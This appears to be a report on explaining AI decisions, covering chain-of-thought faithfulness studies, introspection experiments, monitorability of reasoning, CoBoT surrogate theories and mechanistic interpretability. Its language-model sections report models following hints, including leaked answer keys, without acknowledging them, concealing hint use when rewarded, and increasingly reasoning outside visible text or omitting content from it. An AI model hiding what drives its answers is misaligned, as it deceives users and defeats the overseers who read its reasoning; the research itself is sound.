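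The 2023 letters are better evidence about SCHUFA's practice at the time. All four had the same structure, which suggests that other people who asked that year received similar letters. They are not evidence about insurers or employers, whose models and duties differ. To estimate how often companies reply and how useful the replies are, researchers would have to send the same request to a random sample of companies and count refusals and non-replies as well as answers. They could judge whether an answer was clear and specific, but they would need access to the model to check whether it was faithful.

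## Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

People can ask a large language model why it produced an answer, which they can't do with a scoring formula. Developers train such a model on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given the refused loan application, the model might produce the same response an employee might write: "Refuse. The income is too low and the debts are too high."

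A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. A *self-explanation* written after the answer therefore cannot have influenced that answer. A *chain of thought* is reasoning that the model writes out before answering. Developers train some models, called reasoning models, to do this at length. The answer can depend on this reasoning, but the lender's model might still have refused the applicant because of her name or postcode and written the same sentence about income and debts.

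### Adding a hint to the question

To test whether a model's chain of thought includes what influenced its answer, researchers can ask the model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the hint appears in the chain of thought.

In an influential early study of models' accounts of their own reasoning, published in 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models cues that suggested an answer, such as attributing it to an authority. They found that these cues influenced models whose stated reasoning never mentioned them. According to *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026), the models often invented a logical argument for the suggested answer.

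Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six types of hint in 2025, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the results. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training rewarded exploiting hints, the models used the hints more often but acknowledged doing so in less than 2% of cases.

Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The hints in the table changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second judge, a program, searched for telltale phrases, such as mentions of a professor's opinion, and passed unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

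| What the hint said | Cases | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
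| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The judges disagree most about cases involving the professor's opinion. If a chain of thought mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds, a search for phrases would count it as an acknowledgment, even though it does not admit that the opinion was decisive. The measured rate of faithfulness therefore depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment.

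The acknowledgement rate also depends on the hints. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints, almost twice the rate Anthropic had found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed and the judge used a broader standard. Rates across the 12 models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models had no clear advantage.

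Users who see only the final answer may learn even less. In a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this gap as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so some replies could have omitted the hint just because they were short.

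This kind of experiment checks only the one factor the researchers chose. A chain of thought that acknowledges the hint may still be wrong about everything else. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same input, so some changes of answer may have nothing to do with the hint.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that tests like these become less useful as models improve and the tricks stop working. They start instead from the requirement that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases.

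They gave 18 models descriptions of people and asked, for instance, whether someone had heart disease or earned more than $50,000 a year. Each model answered and explained its answer. Other language models then predicted what it would say about a similar person who differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

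(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the score is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%, and prediction accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The models' own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

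Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the same training shapes a model's answers and its explanations, so the two might match even if the model cannot access the process that produced its answer.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the new case wrong. In one case, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and gave the principle that one should not intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so anyone who relied on the stated principle would have wrongly predicted that it would go straight again.

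The wider results don't show a general pattern of models hiding social bias, although this example could suggest one. In the income task, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading when the new case changed the person's education, but no more likely when it changed their sex or race.

### Reporting how much each factor counted

A lender's customer may want to know how much each factor weighed in a decision. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can report this about their own decisions. The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. One character, Macbeth, was choosing a flat based on five attributes, including its size and ceiling height. The researchers set the weight of each attribute at random, so that the models could not guess it from common sense, and showed the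 models only examples of each character's choices.

Afterwards they estimated the weights behind the models' new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the training, the same models scored 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models were not just guessing what most people want. After the researchers trained the models to report the weights for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

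A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights (0.54² ≈ 0.29). This is clearly better than chance, but the reports would be a poor basis for telling an applicant whether income or debts had counted more. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models inspected anything internally. Training on the choices may also have taught them matching descriptions of the preferences.

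### Noticing a concept that researchers inserted

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested more directly whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal state. The experiment used *activations*, the numbers a network's neurons compute as it processes text.

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded a model's activations just before it responded to a request such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern for the concept "dust". Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added this pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought, named the right concept and reported the detection before mentioning the word. If the model had mentioned the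 word first, it might have worked out the concept from its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, the Claude models in public use never reported one. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model said that it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey warns that even in successful trials, the model may have made up the details, such as what the thought felt like.

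Later experiments found the same ability in other models, and further limits:

- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts on Google's Gemma 3 27B. On average, the model noticed an injection 38.2% of the time, but it always missed 63 of the concepts. Even for the concepts it noticed most reliably, it named the right one only 66.1% of the times it noticed something.
- *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that also process images. The main model noticed and named 33% of 100 new concepts without confusing them with what was in the picture. It raised only 3 false alarms in 972 trials without an injection.
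- *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) replicated the effect in two other models. At many layers, however, an injection also made a model say yes when asked whether *another* model had received one. The effect survived this control only at some layers.
- In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B judged correctly 75.2% of the time whether an injection had occurred. This fell to 37.9% when the prompt included a document favourable to the idea of introspection, mainly because the model then reported an injection in 97% of the trials without one.

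The control trials are good evidence that these reports sometimes depend on the model's internal state. But detecting an unusual pattern is much simpler than identifying which of many ordinary activations led to a refusal.

### Hard problems without visible reasoning

If a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, people who read the steps see at least part of how it solved the problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that models' need to write out the steps is weakening, as are other properties that make them easier to monitor. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out its reasoning, while the limit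 for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

Such figures are rough, but the trend is clearly upward. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated that the model's time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. It also cited an AISI estimate of 30 minutes. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had estimated about three minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5 and found that time horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

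OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, links the trend to how developers build models. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing anything down. Later training by reward, and training on text from other models, can also increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect indicators, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

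AISI also found that newer models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

A person can compare an income and a debt with two thresholds in seconds. If a model can, without writing out its reasoning, solve problems that take a person 30 minutes, it does not need to write anything to make such a loan decision. The decision may still depend on what the model writes, but readers cannot assume that it does. Written reasoning is therefore least certain to have mattered in simple, routine decisions, which include many of the decisions people want explained.

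### A plausible story or part of the cause

Singer and Garzino Demo summarise critics' view that a language model's explanation is at best a plausible rationalisation after the fact. *From Plausible to Actionable* also considers self-explanations unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It adds that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse, so the request may change the behaviour it is meant to explain.

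The hint experiments support the critics' claim that a convincing text is not evidence of its own accuracy, because models regularly write convincing texts that leave out what changed their answer. The results do not support the stronger claim that such texts are never more than stories. Most of the chains of thought in Young's experiment acknowledged the hint, and the explanations in Mayne and colleagues' experiment improved predictions for all 18 models.

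Defenders of written reasoning can reply that when an answer depends on a chain of thought, the text is part of the cause. Young describes how Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting a model's reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it or paraphrasing it. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied considerably from task to task. Where an inserted mistake changes the answer, the text meets Woodward's condition for making a difference.

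But a text can be part of the cause and still be a misleading explanation. Suppose a model is told that a professor chose option C, writes an argument for C because of this, and then answers C because of the argument. The argument influenced the answer, but it leaves out the professor, without whom the model would have written a different argument. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, recommends reading chains of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour, but accepts that some will go unnoticed and that this method may not work for future models. A self-explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it, so the causal argument doesn't support it.

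Defenders also point out that people are unreliable about their own reasons. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. A model does much the same when it follows a hint but gives other reasons for its answer.

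People's accounts of their own reasoning are also sometimes wrong, so if we dismissed a model's account merely for that reason, we would have to dismiss people's accounts too. This does not make the model's account any more accurate. A lender can also rerun a model on the same application with one detail changed, as often as it likes, whereas a loan officer cannot be made to forget the application and decide again. The lender can therefore reasonably expect better evidence of how the model decides than the model's own account.

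### Using such text to explain a decision to someone

The CJEU requires an explanation that people can understand and that describes the procedure "actually applied" to their data. A language model easily produces text that people can understand, but the text alone cannot establish that it describes the procedure actually applied. Such accounts are sometimes wrong, and an applicant who reads "your income was too low" cannot tell whether hers is wrong.

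A lender could treat the model's explanation as a hypothesis and test it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks a model how the input would have to change for its answer to change, makes that edit and checks whether the answer changes. The lender could do the same with the refused application, running the model several times because its answers can vary. It should also change details missing from the explanation, such as the applicant's name and postcode. If the answer changed with the postcode, the explanation would be false or incomplete.

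If the two-threshold network had made the decision, a language model asked to explain it would have no special access to that decision. Its text would be an ordinary post-hoc explanation, and the lender would have to check it against the network.

Regulators may learn more about these problems than loan applicants do. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the EU's code of practice has AI developers report to the EU's AI Office on their evaluations of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. Such a report could give a lender reason not to rely on a model's written reasoning, but it would not explain to an applicant why the model refused her.

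## A theory built from a model's inputs and outputs

A lender that explains its loan refusals with SHAP or a language model needs a new explanation for each question, and two of its explanations may contradict each other. Scientists who face many questions about the same thing build a theory. Physicists, for example, derive both the orbits of the planets and the tides from Newton's law of gravitation. People can test such a theory on its own and use it to answer questions that its author never considered.

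### Statements or structures

Philosophers disagree about what a theory consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Structure of Scientific Theories* (2015) describes an older view, in which a theory is a set of sentences. Some of them state laws, and others connect the terms in those laws to measurements, for example by equating "temperature" with the reading on a reliable thermometer. On this view, a theory of the lender's model would consist of the two-threshold rule and a note that "income" means the monthly figure in euros on the application form.

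The philosopher Bas van Fraassen prefers to think of a theory as a family of structures, which people can describe in different languages. All rules with one income threshold and one debt threshold form such a family, and the lender's rule is the member with thresholds of €3,000 and €10,000. The rule is the same structure whether someone writes it as a sentence, draws it as a flowchart or marks it as an area on a graph. Part of the structure represents the incomes, debts and decisions that people can observe. The thresholds are also part of the structure, but they never appear in the lender's records.

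### Truth or empirical adequacy

Scientific realists hold that science aims at theories that are literally true, including what they imply about things nobody can see. In 1980 van Fraassen proposed a more modest aim. His view, constructive empiricism, requires a theory only to be *empirically adequate*, which means that everything it implies about observable things and events is true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructive Empiricism*). Realists would say that Robert Millikan discovered a property of an invisible particle when he measured the electron's charge, whereas van Fraassen would say that he filled in a number that atomic theory had left open.

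Something is observable in this sense if people could perceive it with their unaided senses in the right circumstances. The moons of Jupiter qualify because an astronaut who got close enough would see them, but electrons do not. For van Fraassen, someone who accepts a theory believes that it is empirically adequate and commits to using it when new phenomena turn up. Scientists may prefer the simpler or more useful of two adequate theories, but he does not regard simplicity as a sign of truth. Few philosophers accept constructive empiricism, although it remains influential.

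### A theory of a black box

Müller and colleagues base their theories of black-box models on constructive empiricism because it does not require them to know a model's "true reasoning". Their example is a classifier that uses shell measurements to estimate whether abalone, a kind of sea snail, are old enough to harvest. Its developers want to know where it fails, a farm worker wants to know why it rejected today's batch, and an auditor wants to know whether it treats different populations alike. Müller and colleagues would answer all three questions from the same record of the model's inputs and outputs.

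They impose three obligations. The theory must agree with every available observation of the model. Its maintainers must revise it by a stated procedure whenever a new observation conflicts with it, and they must document it well enough for outsiders to audit. A complete theory of a black box has five components:

- an *observation base*, which is a growing record of inputs, outputs and any extra measurements, such as LIME scores
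- a *hypothesis class*, which is the family of readable models that the theory comes from
- *algorithms* for building and updating the theory
- an *adequate surrogate*, which is a member of the family that agrees with the whole record
- *documentation* of all of this.

Someone who wants an explanation uses an *interface*, a procedure that takes a question and the current theory and returns an answer. An interface may not alter the theory directly. If a question reveals a case that conflicts with the theory, any change to the theory has to go through the documented update procedure. The worker's explanation and the auditor's report therefore come from the same surrogate, and people can trace both to the same observations. Designers can build the surrogate to match the model and use the interfaces to make answers understandable.

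### Explanations as answers to questions

Van Fraassen also separated theories from explanations. Schuster and Boge quote his view that an explanation relates a theory, a fact and a context, so the same theory can yield different explanations for different people. *Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) had already applied this account to machine learning. In the version it uses, someone asks why P happened rather than any other possibility in a set X. The context supplies a *relevance relation*, which determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. For the refused loan, P is the refusal and X contains refusal and approval. Depending on the context, the relevance relation might admit only changes the applicant could make, only steps in the computation or only legal grounds.

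Naik and Turán want users to specify this relation before anyone designs an explanation method. Chemists, for instance, could specify it in the query languages they already use to describe molecules. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise graphs in which some central point is at most two steps from every other point. Naik and Turán adapted an existing method to return a tree that connects the centre to all the other points. Anyone can confirm that the classification is right by counting the steps in the tree.

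Naik and Turán mention the objection that van Fraassen did not specify what may count as a relevance relation. A lender could choose one that admits only reasons that make it look good. In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, a 2025 paper that preceded the full proposal, Müller, Toborek and colleagues point out that people derive explanations from a theory in van Fraassen's account, but Naik and Turán's framework does not include one. The two proposals fit together well, because a user's relevance relation could define an interface to a stored theory.

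### Five loan applications, one at a time

The algorithm that Müller and colleagues built to construct such theories is called the Constructive Box Theoriser, or CoBoT. Its theories consist of boxes. A box is a range of values for one or more features, together with an output. CoBoT processes each input in four steps:

1. It runs the model to get the output.
2. It runs LIME to score how much each feature counted towards that output, and selects the features with the highest positive scores, up to a limit k.
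3. It looks up the existing boxes for exactly that set of features. If there are none, it creates a box that contains only the new input.
4. If the input lies in a box with the right output, CoBoT changes nothing. Otherwise it adds or repairs boxes.

Here are five applications to the lender with k set to 1, so each box has only one feature. The LIME results are hypothetical, and the one for the third applicant is wrong, because her debts led to the refusal.

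| Applicant | Income | Debts | Model's output | LIME's top feature | What CoBoT does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2,000 | €20,000 | Refusal | Income | Creates a refusal box at an income of €2,000 |
| 2 | €6,000 | €12,000 | Refusal | Debts | Creates a refusal box at debts of €12,000 |
| 3 | €5,000 | €15,000 | Refusal | Income (wrong) | Merges with applicant 1 into a refusal box for incomes from €2,000 to €5,000 |
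| 4 | €4,000 | €5,000 | Approval | Income | Finds a conflict, because €4,000 lies in the refusal box |
| 5 | €2,500 | €8,000 | Refusal | Income | Merges with applicant 1 into a refusal box for incomes from €2,000 to €2,500 |

CoBoT repairs the conflict over applicant 4 by removing the refusal box and giving applicants 1, 3 and 4 a box each. It then tries to join the closest boxes with the same output. Joining applicants 1 and 3 encloses the approval at €4,000 again, so CoBoT undoes the join.

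The finished theory has four boxes: refusal for incomes from €2,000 to €2,500, approval at €4,000, refusal at €5,000, and refusal for debts of €12,000. It matches all five decisions. But the refusal box at €5,000 exists only because of LIME's mistake, and the reason it gives for that decision is false.

Suppose a sixth applicant also earned €5,000, the model approved her, and LIME again selected income. A box for income alone could not separate her from applicant 3, so CoBoT would raise k to 2 and rebuild the theory from the stored observations. If all the positively scored features still did not separate two such cases, the maintainers would have to change what they record.

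One of CoBoT's interfaces returns the box that an input falls into. Another also returns the nearest box for the same features that has a different output, as a kind of counterfactual. Applicant 1 would learn that the nearest approval is at an income of €4,000. This would mislead her, because the model would still refuse her at that income with her debts of €20,000. A higher k would let a box cover both features, but the rules would be longer.

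€4,000 is also exactly what applicant 4 earns, since boxes never extend beyond observed values. An interface could therefore reveal other people's data. Müller and colleagues note that privacy rules may restrict what people store in the observation base and who can query it.

### Twenty boxes for 4,177 abalone

For their demonstration, Müller and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 32 neurons to sort abalone into three classes using seven measurements. Its validation accuracy was 64%. The theory is about the network and has to reproduce its mistakes too, so the low accuracy is not evidence against the theory.

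CoBoT processed all 4,177 abalone with k set to 3. It changed its boxes for 187 of them (4.5%) and never had to raise k. It ended with 20 boxes for 16 sets of features. Two of the boxes contained only one abalone each. A person can read 20 rules with at most three conditions each, but not the network's weights.

### Agreement guaranteed by construction

The 20 boxes agree with the network about all 4,177 abalone, but this is less impressive than it sounds because CoBoT changes the boxes whenever they disagree with an observation. In the worst case, it gives every abalone its own box. Karl Popper distrusted theories that people can adjust to fit anything. He called a change to a theory ad hoc if it accounts for one difficulty and has no other testable consequences, and a box around a single abalone nearly fits that description.

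The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher about this kind of agreement. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts heads for the next toss. Another predicts all 100 tosses before any are made, including heads for the last, and the first 99 turn out as predicted. Both end up with the same list, but most people would trust the second person's prediction of the hundredth toss more.

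Observations can still support a theory that was built to fit them. In an example from the philosopher Colin Howson, people repeatedly draw tickets from an urn and use the share of black tickets drawn to estimate the share in the urn. The draws support the estimate even though it was calculated from them, because only one number could be adjusted. CoBoT can add as many boxes as it needs, so a theory that agrees with the observations is only weakly supported by that agreement. The small number of boxes is better evidence, since memorising the abalone one by one could have taken thousands of boxes. CoBoT also checks each abalone against the existing boxes before changing them, and the boxes already fitted 95.5% of the time.

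In their 2025 paper, Müller and colleagues also required a theory to perform well enough on unseen data. They dropped this requirement in 2026, arguing that the theory's task is to reproduce the available observations and that trust should rest on maintaining it through a transparent process. They did not test the 20 boxes on any abalone held back from CoBoT.

The 2026 definition of adequacy is weaker than van Fraassen's, which requires a theory to fit all observable phenomena, including ones that nobody ever observes. Bradley Monton and van Fraassen defended this requirement by arguing that scientists who cared only about what people had already observed would have no scientific reason to run new experiments. Similarly, a lender could keep its theory adequate by the 2026 definition without ever testing it on an unusual applicant. The lender's commitment to repair the theory would help only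 after a case had contradicted it.

### Predicting without running the model

The 2025 paper reports tests on held-back data for three networks. CoBoT's theories of the abalone network matched between 83% and 98% of new cases, depending on the attribution method and k. For a network that identifies types of dried bean, the range was 74% to 97%. For a network trained on breast cancer data, the theories matched 87% to 98% of new cases with Integrated Gradients but fewer than 50% with LIME, which gave no feature a positive score in 56% of cases.

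These figures do not measure how well someone could predict the networks' outputs from the boxes, because CoBoT already has the network's output when it places a new case. It first runs the network to get that output, then runs the attribution method to find which boxes apply. The case counts as a success if one of those boxes contains it and has the same output as the network.

Without the model, the boxes can give contradictory answers. For example, an applicant with an income of €4,000 and debts of €12,000 falls in an approval box for her income and a refusal box for her debts. Müller and colleagues regard such overlaps as harmless because, according to LIME, the model used different features in the two cases. But applying LIME to a new applicant requires running the model many times.

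The choice of features can even reveal the output. LIME calculates its scores for the output that the network has just produced, and a feature that counts towards a refusal counts against an approval. The abalone theory has 20 boxes for 16 sets of features, so at least 12 sets have only one box, and all the abalone in each of those sets got the same class. Müller and colleagues noticed that many feature sets went with a single class and took this to mean that the features alone separate the classes. However, LIME used the class as an input when it selected those features, so this is not independent evidence about the network.

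A stricter test would be to give someone the 20 boxes and the measurements of new abalone, without the network's outputs or the LIME scores, and count how many classifications they predict correctly. The framework allows this. Müller and colleagues suggest that others build theories from different families of models, such as logistic regression. A theory that used only the original features would make predictions people could check.

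### Ordinary global surrogates

An engineer who trains a small decision tree to imitate the lender's whole model gets such predictions without extra effort. She can use the tree to predict the model's decision from a new applicant's income and debts, then run the model to check. The tree is therefore more testable than CoBoT's boxes.

But developers usually accept that a surrogate gets some recorded cases wrong, and they do not commit to fixing it. If the tree disagrees with the model on 5% of past applicants, the lender cannot use it to explain those decisions. CoBoT's boxes at least match every recorded decision.

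Müller and colleagues also considered whether two existing rule-based methods, Anchors and CFIRE, could produce theories. Adding a rule for every new case could keep a collection of Anchors rules consistent, but users cannot limit the length of the rules, and it is unclear which of them should apply to an unseen case. CFIRE combines local explanations into rules for the whole model. It looks for sets of features that often occur together, so the rules may still not fit an unusual case after an update. Its rules for different outputs can also overlap.

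### Rival theories that fit equally well

More than one theory will fit any set of observations, however large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares this to drawing a curve through points on a graph, since infinitely many curves pass through any finite number of points. CoBoT's four boxes and the lender's actual rule both fit the five loan applications.

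Worrall (2011), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, distinguishes theories that fit the same data from theories that share all their observable consequences. Van Fraassen's example of the second kind is Newton's physics, which yields the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant speed, so no experiment could settle which is true. The two loan theories merely fit the same data, and Worrall sees no reason to regard such rivals as equally well supported. The engineer can test them more easily than most scientists can test rival theories, by entering an invented applicant with an income of €5,000 and no debts. The rule predicts an approval, but the other theory predicts a refusal because the applicant's income falls in a refusal box.

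In the 2025 experiments, CoBoT produced two rival theories of the abalone network from the same 1,671 abalone, with at most four features per box. It built 13 boxes for 12 sets of features with LIME, and 99 boxes for 62 sets with Integrated Gradients. Both theories fitted all the network's outputs, but they would give an auditor very different impressions of which features mattered.

Müller and colleagues reply that extra measurements reduce the number of rival theories. If the record includes attribution scores, a theory has to fit those as well as the outputs. They add that people may choose among the remaining theories by usefulness, as van Fraassen allows. In 2025 they extended this to the choice of attribution method, recommending whichever is most practical.

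The first part of this reply depends on the accuracy of the attribution scores, and attribution methods often disagree. The second part raises the question of who finds a theory useful. A lender might prefer a theory that does not mention postcodes, while a refused applicant may need to know whether her postcode affected the decision. Whether it did is a question about what the model did, so it cannot be settled by which theory is more convenient.

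### When the model changes

A theory of this kind applies to one version of a model. Müller and colleagues assume that the model's behaviour stays fixed, and suggest starting a new theory if developers retrain or replace the model. Engineers can still run the new version on the stored inputs and record its outputs.

The old theory would remain useful. Someone who contests a refusal needs an account of the version of the model that refused her, even if the lender has since replaced it. People who asked SCHUFA why their rating fell when its scoring system changed could have got an answer from comparing a theory of the old system with a theory of the new one. But a lender that retrained its model every week would soon have dozens of theories to maintain. Müller and colleagues leave it to future work to develop methods for models that change often.

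### Are a network's internals unobservable?

In physics, van Fraassen's caution applies to things like electrons, which nobody can perceive from any position. In 2025, Müller and colleagues applied it to the "true reasoning" of a black box, which they called unobservable. The comparison is doubtful. A loan applicant who cannot see the lender's weights is like an observer too far from Jupiter to see its moons. An engineer with access to the model can read every weight, change one and run the model again.

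Müller and colleagues could answer that the weights are observable but the reasoning is not, because "reasoning" is an interpretation of what the weights do together. This fairly describes a large network, where people can read all the weights without understanding them. It justifies caution about claims to have found the true reasoning, but it doesn't justify excluding the weights from the evidence.

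Their framework allows such evidence, since the observation base may include any measurement people can derive from the model. Maintainers could record the activations of the model's neurons and require the theory to fit those too. In the lender's network, the activations would have exposed LIME's mistake about applicant 3. Her income of €5,000 makes neuron A output 1, so she passed the income test. The model refused her because her debts of €15,000 make neuron B output 0.

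## A theory of a model's internal workings

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside neural networks for the reasons behind their outputs, such as the failed debt test in neuron B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. A mechanistic explanation names the internal parts that produce a behaviour and shows how they work together. If it holds for all inputs, it can serve as a theory of the model. Researchers can test it by changing those parts as well as by trying new inputs.

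### Finding parts and changing them

Researchers usually start by looking for an internal pattern that correlates with something recognisable in the input. They call these patterns features too, so this report uses "internal feature" to distinguish them from inputs such as income. In the lender's network, neuron A outputs 1 exactly when the income is at least €3,000. This correlation doesn't show that the neuron affects the decision.

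The engineer tests whether the neuron matters by changing its value and running the rest of the network. For the applicant whom LIME got wrong, A is 1 and B is 0, so the output neuron's total is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 and the network refuses. If the engineer sets B to 1 without changing the application, the total rises to 0 and the network approves. The failed debt test therefore made the difference. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, made inside the model. Researchers also delete a part of the network or replace its value with an average, which they call ablation.

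Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore often train a second network to express the neurons' activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. They then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

### Causal abstraction

Once the engineer knows what A and B do, she can state a simple algorithm: check the income, check the debts, and approve if both pass. Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether such an algorithm matches a network. It needs a map that translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables, here from A to "income high enough" and from B to "debts low enough". The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if two procedures give the same result for every input and every change that the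 claim covers:

- change part of the network, run it, and translate the result
- translate first, then make the corresponding change in the algorithm and run that.

*Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a short survey, credits Geiger and colleagues with first applying this idea to the interpretation of AI models. Their *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a theoretical foundation for the whole field. A common check is the *interchange intervention*, in which researchers run the network on two inputs and copy an internal value from one run into the other:

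| Run | Income | Debts | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | €2,000 | €8,000 | 0 | 1 | Refusal |
| Second applicant | €5,000 | €15,000 | 1 | 0 | Refusal |
| First applicant, with A copied from the second | €2,000 | €8,000 | 1 | 1 | Approval |

The algorithm gives the same result, because the second applicant's income and the first applicant's debts both pass.

A rival algorithm checks both conditions in a single step and stores the result. Suppose someone claims that neuron A holds this result. The network refused both applicants, so if the claim were true, copying neuron A's value from one applicant to the other would not change the output. But the copy changes the output to an approval, so the claim is false. The two algorithms give the same output for every possible application, so no one could distinguish them using only inputs and outputs.

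### A network that adds with angles

The best-studied mechanistic explanation concerns addition modulo a prime p, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to do this with p = 113. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the network eventually got nearly all the others right.

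Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to work with angles:

1. It turns each number a into a point on a circle, with the coordinates cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p). It does this for several whole numbers k, called frequencies, each of which spaces the numbers differently around the circle.
2. It combines the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
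3. It gives each candidate answer c a score, a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over its frequencies, and outputs the candidate with the highest score.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, and for the right answer this happens at every frequency. Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. With the frequencies 1 and 2, weighted equally, the scores are:

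| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads the runners-up by only 0.38 with one frequency, but by 1.60 with two. The network for p = 113 used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

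Evidence from several parts of the network supports this account. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present where the network encodes its input numbers, and later parts of the network used five of those six. The predicted cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. In the middle of the network, 433 of the 512 neurons each largely followed a single frequency.

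Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network and measured the effect on its loss, a number that rises as its predictions get worse. Before the intervention, the loss was about 0.00000024.

| Change to the network | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons with fitted formulas | 3% higher |
| Keep only ten combinations of neurons, a sine and a cosine for each frequency | 50% lower |
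| Remove those ten combinations and keep everything else | 5.27, worse than guessing |
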